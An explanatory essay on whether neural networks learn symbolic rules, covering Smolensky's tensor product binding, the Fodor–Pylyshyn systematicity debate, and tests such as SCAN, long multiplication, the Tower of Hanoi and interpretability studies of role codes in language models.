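Shared weights let a network treat every position alike, but they don't record who loves whom. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Paul Smolensky proposed representing each role and each person as a vector, or list of numbers, and multiplying the vectors to bind a person to a role.

Let the roles be agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), and the people be John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1). Adding the four vectors would give (2, 2) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Smolensky's method instead multiplies every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector. The result, called the outer product, is a grid with a row for each number in the person's vector and a column for each number in the role's. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of a grid.

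| Sentence | Agent | Patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | John × agent = [1 0; 0 0] | Mary × patient = [0 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| Mary loves John | Mary × agent = [0 0; 1 0] | John × patient = [0 1; 0 0] | [0 1; 1 0] |

The two sums differ, so the network can tell the sentences apart. To find the agent, it multiplies each row by the agent vector (1, 0) and adds up the products. For "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for John. For "Mary loves John", the result is (0, 1), the vector for Mary. The verb can have its own role in the same way.

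Recovery is exact here because the two roles don't overlap. If patient were (0.6, 0.8), the grid for "John loves Mary" would be [1 0; 0.6 0.8], and recovering the agent would give (1, 0.6), which is John with some of Mary mixed in. Gerald Penn's lecture slides, *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, add that exact recovery is still possible if the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In this example, multiplying the grid by (1, −0.75) cancels the patient and returns John exactly.

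Smolensky (1987) pointed out that the representation "saturates gracefully" as structures grow, so errors increase gradually. A sentence can fill a role in a larger one, as in "Bill knows that John loves Mary", but each level of nesting multiplies the number of units needed by the number of roles. With three roles and 1,000 units per word, one level takes 3,000 units and five levels take 243,000.

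### Fodor's rejoinder

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected to Smolensky's proposal in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). When a symbolic machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John". Smolensky's grid has no separate item for John, only numbers from which the symbol for John could be calculated. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a part that is not physically present cannot cause anything, so the network's operations cannot respond to it.

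The arithmetic is a good answer to this. A fixed set of weights can swap the two columns of the grid, which turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same weights work for people who did not appear in the network's training. If Bill is (0.6, 0.8), the grid for "Bill loves Mary" is [0.6 0; 0.8 1]. The swap turns it into [0 0.6; 1 0.8], where the agent is Mary, (0, 1), and the patient is Bill, (0.6, 0.8). The result depends on who filled which role, even though the network never extracts Bill from the grid.

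Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that an explanation of systematicity has to show that it follows from the architecture as a matter of natural law. Showing that a network can be systematic is not enough, they said, because someone could just as well build one that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, observed that if they are right, it is doubtful that any existing network would do better than Smolensky's.

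Symbol systems may not meet this standard either. A programmer can write a symbolic program that stores whole sentences as single symbols, like a phrase book, and it will have all the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in networks. To rule this out, Fodor and Pylyshyn have to assume that the mind builds its sentences from reusable parts with general rules. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa concluded that neither side had explained systematicity. If defenders of symbols may add an assumption, connectionists may add one too, for example that evolution and learning favour networks that reuse what they have learned.

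Few people changed sides. *On being systematically connectionist*, a paper from the 1990s, reports no known case of a major defender of symbols conceding in print that a network explained systematicity. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* concludes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that the networks offered as counterexamples, including Smolensky's, do not refute its conclusion.

Smolensky's network doesn't fall clearly on either side of the original dilemma. When its roles don't overlap, it does exactly what a symbol system does, and Fodor could fairly call it an implementation. But overlapping roles can produce mixtures such as (1, 0.6), which are neither John nor Mary. The symbolic description is then only approximately true, and the underlying network explains the errors.

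### What each side predicted

The predictions about people were the easiest to compare. Pinker developed the critique of the past-tense network into a theory that people use two mechanisms, a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. Connectionists expected a single network to handle both kinds of verb.

| Question | Rule and memory | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| How do children start adding -ed? | Suddenly, once they have the rule | Gradually |
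| Does a verb's sound or meaning affect the regular ending? | No | Yes, to some degree |
| Can brain damage impair the rule and leave the memory intact? | Yes | No, because there is no separate rule to damage |

In 2002 the two sides reviewed the evidence in the same journal, and each concluded that it supported its own account. Rumelhart and McClelland had also predicted, without relying on a rival theory, that native speakers would occasionally use double endings such as "dripted", mostly on verbs that end in the sound p or k.

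Fodor and Pylyshyn said they were "prepared to bet" that most animals are systematic too. An animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They expected that networks without structured representations would normally have gaps, where a network could learn one of these choices but not the other. Their view implied that a network without such gaps must contain symbols. They meant that literally, with the parts of a thought corresponding to physical parts of the system that cause its behaviour.

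Marcus made the clearest prediction about machines. He said the networks popular in 1998 would not learn to extend a universal rule beyond the range of their training examples. Hadley examined six networks that seemed to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and he wanted a similarly strict test for language. To pass, a network trained on a noun only as the subject of a sentence would have to process it correctly as the object.

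In Smolensky's theory, by contrast, a network could bind people to roles without a separate physical symbol for each person. Someone who knew the role vectors could work out who had which role from activity spread over many units. The network's mistakes should increase gradually as it stores more bindings in the same units, and it should most often confuse roles whose vectors overlap.

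## Do neural networks generalise by rule?

Marcus predicted in 1998 that the networks popular at the time would not extend a universal rule beyond the range of their training examples. Researchers have since tested much larger networks, often on tasks whose rules they wrote themselves. A wrong answer can mean that the network never learned the rule, that it applies the rule unreliably, as most people do when they multiply large numbers in their heads, or that the test is faulty. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish these explanations. A network that lacks the rule should fail even on short problems if they combine familiar parts in a new way, whereas one that applies the rule unreliably should do well on short problems and worse on long ones.

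### "Jump" and "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where LTURN is a left turn. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the action they follow, so anyone who knows what "jump" means should also know what "jump twice" means.

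Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and was then the usual choice for translation. They trained each version on some of the commands and tested it on others.

| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of the set | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that take up to 22 actions | All that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
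| "Turn left" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

One of the networks got about 93% of new commands right after training on a random 4% of the set, so it was not just memorising whole commands. But it needed to have seen each part used in a sequence with others. LTURN occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had practised producing it within a sequence, whereas JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". The network's vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The closest vector to that for "jump" was the one for "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not learned to treat "jump" as another verb of the same kind.

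More examples helped, but gradually. With eight combinations of "jump" in the training set, the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Someone who had understood that "x twice" means "x x" would not need 32 examples. On the easier "turn left" test, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A slip should be less likely on the shorter command, so this looks like a missing rule. The failure on long commands had more than one cause. Much of the trouble was that the best network stopped too soon, since its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when the experimenters told it how long its answer should be.

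*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones but still made unsystematic errors. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues got a language model to score at least 99% on SCAN, including the long commands, by giving it 14 worked examples of how to break commands into parts. Those examples supplied the method, and the model may have seen SCAN in training, since it had been online for years, but the result shows that a network can carry out the rules.

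*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) still cites the original SCAN experiment as evidence that neural networks struggle with composite reasoning. The experiment is good evidence about recurrent networks trained from scratch on SCAN's commands alone, but weak evidence about current language models. High scores on SCAN are also limited evidence, since *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

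### A network that practised combining words

Lake and Baroni had assumed, without testing anyone, that people would find the "jump" test easy. They later tested 25 people on an invented language in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). They showed each person 14 instructions, with the meaning of each given as a row of coloured circles, then asked for the meanings of ten new instructions. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles.

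The network they compared with people was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with no symbolic parts. They trained it on a long series of small tasks like this one, each with its own hidden rules. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so memorising them didn't help, and the network had to work out each language from the examples it was given. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

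| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from the best of ten training runs, with the network choosing at random among its likely answers. When it always gave its most likely answer, it made no mistakes. The resemblance to human errors is less impressive than it seems, because Lake and Baroni had put errors of the same kinds into the training answers, at roughly the rate they had seen in people. With a similar training method, a network's error rate on SCAN's "jump" test fell below 1%. Devitt reported in a New York University press release that both people and the specially trained network did better than GPT-4 on the invented language.

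The obvious objection is that the networks got the skill from their training. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that each test task is new, but training has made working out new combinations a familiar kind of problem. It suggests that people may be no different, since an adult has followed many thousands of instructions and the brain may also have learned from experience how to combine words. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers some support for this. Like people, its networks, which were trained in a similar way, learned new rules better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

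A more serious problem is that the skill extends little beyond what the network practised. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the 2023 network and got 95.2% on new questions from Lake and Baroni's validation tasks. But of the 200 sets of rules in those tasks, 178 used a combination of rule forms that had already occurred in training, and only one contained a new form. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word instructions to 64.5% on eight-word ones, although the network had trained on all these lengths. At nine words, one more than the longest instructions in training, it was 16.3%. The network almost never produced an answer of more than eight symbols, because it had learned to stop there. The 2023 test of longer instructions was much easier, because they only had to be longer than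 the examples shown with the question.

Unreliable execution could explain the decline between two and eight words, but it less easily explains other results. The network scored zero on rules whose output was a single copy of one argument, a very simple form absent from its training. It could also answer both parts of a two-step instruction but still fail to combine them. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar pieces and has not learned rules in general.

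*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) goes further and argues that the network's unsystematic errors show it is not human-like. The errors alone do not show this, since the people in the 2023 study were wrong about a fifth of the time. A better comparison would give people the longer instructions and new rule forms that the network failed on.

Large language models get a much wider range of practice from ordinary text. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note that such a model can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in its training data. They think a gap remains between networks and people in combining familiar parts, but that it is smaller than ever. They add that small changes in spelling or tone can alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, which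 would not happen in a system that worked purely by rule.

### Multiplying long numbers

Multiplication is a convenient test because the rule is exact and nobody can memorise all the answers. *Solving the multiplication problem of a large language model system* (2023) quotes results from Nouha Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy was 59% for pairs of three-digit numbers, 4% for four digits and 0% for five. One of the wrong answers the paper lists is 83,395,093 for the product of 9,247 and 9,019. The correct product is 83,398,693, so GPT-4 got the first four digits and the last two right.

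The middle digits of the answer are the hardest. The last digit depends only on 7 × 9, and the first few follow from the rough size of the numbers. The fourth digit from the right depends on four products and any carry from the columns to its right. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found the same pattern in two smaller models, which were accurate at both ends of the answer and poor in the middle. This suggests they used partial methods for different digits instead of the procedure taught in school.

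More training on arithmetic did not fully solve the problem. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discusses MathGLM, a two-billion-weight network trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with less than 7% for GPT-4, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that such networks generalise by similarity to their training examples and never learn the multiplication algorithm, which a pocket calculator has built in.

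That may be true of MathGLM, but it is too strong a claim about neural networks in general. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 to write out the steps of a multiplication, then gradually removed the steps from its training. The model then multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so it could have seen only a tiny fraction of them in training. However, it had trained on numbers of that length, so the result does not show that it could multiply 20-digit numbers.

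Writing out the steps makes long multiplication much easier, but reasoning models still make mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked three reasoning models from 2025 to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. They believe that the models attend slightly to irrelevant digits at each step, and that these small disturbances add up until one of them changes the output. In one simple case, their formula for accuracy is

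a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the problem and r is the model's level of noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A model can therefore seem to lose an ability quite suddenly although its noise level has not changed.

The general formula fitted the results for multiplication well. When prompted to label each digit with its place, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. That is hard to explain if Flash had not learned how to multiply. The formula did not fit Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because Pro switched between methods for numbers of different lengths. It fitted once the prompt prescribed a single method. So a model's errors may come from switching between procedures as well as from mistakes in carrying them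 out.

A model that can run code avoids all this, since one line of Python multiplies whole numbers of any practical length exactly. The model only has to copy the numbers correctly.

### Changing the details of a problem

School word problems test whether a model can choose the right calculation as well as perform it. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned problems from a popular benchmark into templates, so that the names and numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. Models' scores varied between versions of the same problem, and generally fell when the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but was not lowered scores more. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, the added detail was that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

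Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models imitate reasoning they have seen in training. Subtracting the small kiwis does suggest that, since their size doesn't affect the count. But nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, and irrelevant numbers mislead schoolchildren too. The Apple team did not give the altered problems to people, so their results cannot show whether irrelevant numbers mislead the models more than they mislead people. Researchers have tested both people and language models on logic problems, and Griffiths and colleagues report that knowledge of the world interferes with how both judge whether an argument is valid.

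Such changes disrupt newer models less, but Pashby's kinship puzzles with invented words showed that they still have some effect. Planning problems show a similar pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly written ones, compared with 234 for the strongest conventional planning program. It did worse when meaningless labels replaced the names of objects and actions, but remained competitive. GPT-3.5 had solved none.

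### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of whether reasoning models follow rules uses the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it. The smallest number of moves, M(n), is 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so two disks take three, three take seven, and n take 2ⁿ − 1. The rule stays the same for any number of disks, but each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

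In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to several reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon scored close to zero, which the researchers called a "complete accuracy collapse". As the models neared this point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took the collapse as proof that even reasoning models fail on problems unlike those in their training.

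Some versions of another puzzle, river crossing, had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply credited mostly to the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that six or more pairs cannot get across under these rules if the boat holds only three people. The Apple team had counted every answer to these impossible versions as a failure.

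Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version of their paper and replied that the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

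Lawsen's other main objection, that a full answer to a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle is too long for a model to write, explains little of the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten fragments of text per move, the models had room to write out the solution for 12 disks, and Lawsen conceded that most of them failed before nine. Lawsen suggested that they stopped early to keep their answers short, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still struggled from about eight disks.

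In many cases the models made a wrong move. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that had seven disks to move. After 22 correct moves, it lost track of where the disks were and put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with invalid moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

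Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point. They considered this especially damaging because following a method should be easier than finding one. The models are also unlikely to have failed for lack of a rule, since the prompt contained it. A small chance of error at each move is enough to make the success rate collapse as disks are added. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts.

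Real errors are not independent, and Raju and Netrapalli found that their own formula fitted better than this simple calculation. They supplied an explicit rule for choosing each move and shuffled the disks' labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the formula predicts. But accumulated noise may not explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12, although the same method solves both.

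If unreliable execution is the main problem, checking each step should help, and it does. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that asks a language model for one move at a time, collects several answers, and chooses between them by vote. It solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Without such checks, even a model that was right on 99.9999% of moves would have only a 35% chance of doing this. The system's designers divided the task into steps and added the voting, so its success does not show that a model would organise the work this way unaided.

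These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how many disks the strongest models of late 2026 could manage without code. The Apple team also did not measure how people would do. Someone who had to dictate 255 moves without touching the disks or taking notes would probably lose track too. But people usually have the disks in front of them, and a model can write down the position after each move.

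Writing a program is another way to show knowledge of a rule. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that the program is probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student asking to use software in a calculus exam. The objection is fair because the puzzle is famous, and a model could recite the program without understanding it. A puzzle with newly invented rules would be a better test, because a model would have to turn those rules into a program itself.

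## Do trained networks form symbols of their own?

Researchers often cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it has learned a rule, but they can also read the activity of every unit in the network, change it, and run the network again.

### Testing for a symbol

Finding units that track something is weak evidence of a symbol, because the network may not use them. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to read a row of tokens and then produce the same number of tokens. In one network, the activity of two units closely followed the count. But when the researchers copied those units' activity from one sequence into another, the network's output matched the copied count only 40% of the time.

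This kind of intervention is the standard test. The experimenter writes a symbolic procedure that would solve the task, such as one with a variable for the count, looks for a pattern of activity that might hold the variable's value, and replaces that pattern with the corresponding one from another input. If the network uses the pattern as the procedure uses its variable, the output should change to what the procedure would give with the new value. Grant and colleagues had much more success with patterns spread over many units than with single units.

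*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Meta's Llama 3 70B. The model was given two examples of a pattern made from random words, such as "cup moon cup" and "tree shoe tree", and had to complete a third, "lamp door …". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "lamp", whereas for an ABB pattern it would be "door". The model got 95% right. Marcus had used the same two patterns with babies.

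To separate a word from its role, the researchers compared examples like "cup moon cup" and "moon cup cup". The third word is "cup" in both, but it plays role A in the first and role B in the second. Moving the activity at that position from one context to the other shifted the model from "lamp" towards "door", as expected if the activity stored the role. If it had stored only the word, the move would have changed nothing.

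The effect came from fairly few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which of these roles comes next, and heads in the late layers find the word with that role in the unfinished example. When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all were disabled.

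Each of these experiments used only 20 prompts, and the task is very simple. The codes for A and B also kept some trace of the particular words, so they were not pure variables. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model approximates the symbolic procedure.

### Rebuilding a network's activity from symbols

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a broader claim. They asked whether a formula built from symbols could replace all the activity with which a network represents its input. The formula is based on tensor products, Smolensky's method of binding by multiplication:

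v = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector for an element, such as a letter, and each r is the vector for its role, such as "third in the list". The symbol ⊗ denotes the outer product. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum to match how the network lays out its vectors.

The first network they studied reads a list of letters, compresses it into one vector, and writes the list backwards. The researchers chose a set of roles and adjusted the formula until its vectors were as close as possible to the network's. They then gave the formula's vectors to the half of the network that writes the answer. When each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, the answers were at least 99.98% correct in all ten copies of the network. Positions from the left alone gave a poor result, so the formula does not work with just any set of roles.

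The same roles worked for four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. The lowest average accuracy was 97.3%. Another scheme identifies each letter by its two neighbours, as Rumelhart and McClelland had done for sounds in their past-tense network. It did worse despite having 729 roles instead of 21, so having more numbers to adjust did not by itself make a scheme more accurate.

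McCoy and colleagues then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short Python program returns, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of each question with vectors from the formula. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks. For this to work, the formula had to use roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and let each word's vector also contain information about earlier words.

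The formula also specifies exactly how to edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, the researchers subtract the code for "polite" as the object's adjective and add the code for "polite" as the subject's adjective. When the model is then asked to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, it should output "The polite economists stop the tourists."

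| Edit inside GPT-OSS | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a clause such as "who recommended the astronauts" from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the runner" from object to subject | 89.2% |

The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. The researchers could usually change a word by editing only the vectors at its position, but changing the word's role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors at other positions. The model therefore seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

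A network could pass all these tests with a separate code for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", like the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out when fitting the formula, then tested it on them. If the network's codes for known combinations were unrelated to its codes for new ones, the formula would place the elements correctly only by chance, or one time in six with three new combinations. It did clearly better than this for nearly all the networks, which means that most of them build the codes from reusable parts. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one of the small transformers on interleaving.

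However, the networks themselves had been trained on these combinations, so the test shows that their codes are orderly but not that they can handle new combinations. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks often made errors when a word that had appeared in training only as a subject, such as "hedgehog", appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly codes only for the combinations in its training data. The method also requires a person to guess the roles, and it describes the finished vectors without explaining how the network computes them.

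### What makes a role code appear?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then swapped the codes for the two roles and measured the "flip rate", the share of answers that changed to what the opposite rule would give. The flip rate was close to zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. When the vocabulary had only 100 tokens, it was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for networks trained on ten.

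The design of the network mattered much less. A plain multilayer network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. This is evidence against the view that a network needs built-in machinery for symbols, at least for a task this small. The small transformers developed only the first of the mechanisms found in Llama. They applied the rule differently, by gradually rotating the codes for the two candidate words until the right one was in the position that determines the output.

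In another experiment, Li and Webb tied tokens to roles, so that some appeared only as A and others only as B. As the share of tied tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, but accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed nearly perfect. Two networks can therefore give the same answers even when only one has a role code that the test can detect.

They then gave the tied tokens each other's roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed when all the tokens had been tied, but networks with larger vocabularies passed, even though no token had ever played its new role in training. This is a small version of Hadley's test with subjects and objects. Small vocabularies gave low flip rates even without tied tokens, so the fall from 98% probably occurred in networks with larger vocabularies, which still generalised. If so, a network with a low flip rate may still have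 the rule, and may store the role in a form that the experimenters did not look for.

Role codes can also appear late in training. Some of Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies first solved the task using simple statistics and developed role codes only long after their answers were accurate. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière saw a similar change in a transformer that had to follow chains of assignments, such as a = b and b = 7, among irrelevant ones. At first it guessed numbers, then it favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally it learned to follow the chain to the right value.

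### How an intervention can mislead

An experimenter who searches long enough for a code that passes the test may find one that the network does not use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They even achieved a perfect score with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to finish a sentence about John and Mary in which John hands someone a drink, so the right answer is "Mary". These models could not work that out, so the perfect score came from the translation. Experimenters therefore have to restrict the translations in advance, usually to linear ones.

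Even linear translations can mislead. Suppose a network's activity includes two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but the network never uses it to choose a verb. The second, n, makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive, and it is −1 for both words. An experimenter can describe this activity by g and the difference n − g without losing information. For "man", the difference is 0. If the experimenter changes g to +1, the value for "woman", and keeps the difference at 0, n also becomes +1 and the verb becomes plural. The network then appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs, even though it gives "woman" a singular verb.

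Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, used a linear translation to find this false rule in a real language model. They also found a more plausible one. A translation for Llama 3.1 8B seemed to isolate the "carry the one" step in adding two-digit numbers, and changing it altered the answer by ten, as it should. But when they deleted this part of the activity, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not depend on it, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

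The main studies of symbols are less exposed to this problem. Yang and colleagues moved activity directly from one context to another, without a trained translation, and showed that disabling the heads ruined performance. McCoy and colleagues did train a translation, but to reproduce the network's activity rather than to make the edits succeed. Grant and colleagues' work is more vulnerable because they searched for patterns that passed the test. When they allowed a wider range of linear translations, two different counting procedures fitted the same network more than 95% of the time.

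### What is computed and how

People combine familiar ideas, produce sentences they have never heard, and learn from few examples. Cognitive scientists long took these abilities as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols, but networks now have all three to a considerable degree. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities alone can no longer show that human thought works by manipulating symbols.

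They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what a good solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and a third level covers its physical parts. For example, aerodynamics explains why a wing can produce lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a bird flies. On this view, logic and grammar may describe the problems that minds solve without describing the steps they take to solve them.

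Griffiths and colleagues concede that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code. Language models also need trillions of words, whereas a person learns a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million. When researchers trained networks on amounts closer to a child's, the results were much less impressive. The networks may therefore have taken their symbolic structure from the people who wrote the data. The experiments with artificial patterns do not rule this out, because a program with explicit rules generated those patterns. But children also learn from people who already use language, so the networks' dependence on such data does not show that symbols must be innate.

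The argument from behaviour is sound within its limits, but studies of networks' internals partly reverse its effect. If the networks that behave systematically contain role codes, systematic behaviour was a reasonable clue to symbols after all. Yang and colleagues see their results as partial support for Fodor and Pylyshyn for this reason, although the symbols they found were learned. Li and Webb's networks with tied tokens are a reason not to rely too heavily on systematic behaviour as a clue.

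### Do networks replace, implement or approximate symbols?

Researchers draw three conclusions from this work. Eliminativists think networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of thought, except as a rough summary. Implementationalists, following Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can do what a symbol system does only by implementing one. Smolensky proposed an intermediate view, which McCoy and colleagues call limitivism, that networks approximate symbol systems and match them exactly only in an ideal limit.

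| View | Effect of editing a role code | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Networks replace symbols | No simple code works for new combinations, or the network performs as well without it | Depends on similarity to training examples |
| Networks implement symbols exactly | Works for any value in any role | Occasional slips, unrelated to the values involved |
| Networks approximate symbols | Usually works | More errors for some values than others, in a predictable way |

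The edits to GPT-OSS are evidence against the first view for most of the tasks McCoy and colleagues studied. Arithmetic is the exception, because their formula did not generalise well to new combinations in arithmetic, and the carrying step that seemed to exist in Llama turned out to be unnecessary. Language models' errors in the middle digits of long multiplications also suggest a mixture of partial methods.

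It is harder to tell whether the symbols are exact or approximate. McCoy and colleagues rely most on an experiment with the vector that a language model forms at the full stop after a sentence. They trained a second network to reconstruct complicated sentences from these vectors. It got 71% of the sentences exactly right from the vectors in a middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's imitations of those vectors, although it had never trained on the imitations. They infer that the model's vectors have a slightly blurred symbolic structure and that the formula sharpens it.

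But the formula had an advantage because the researchers gave it every word of the sentence in its correct position, while the model's own vector may have lost some. An exact symbol system that lost words would produce the same gap, so this result does not rule out the implementationalist view. Neither does the edits' 90.3% success rate, since the failures could be random.

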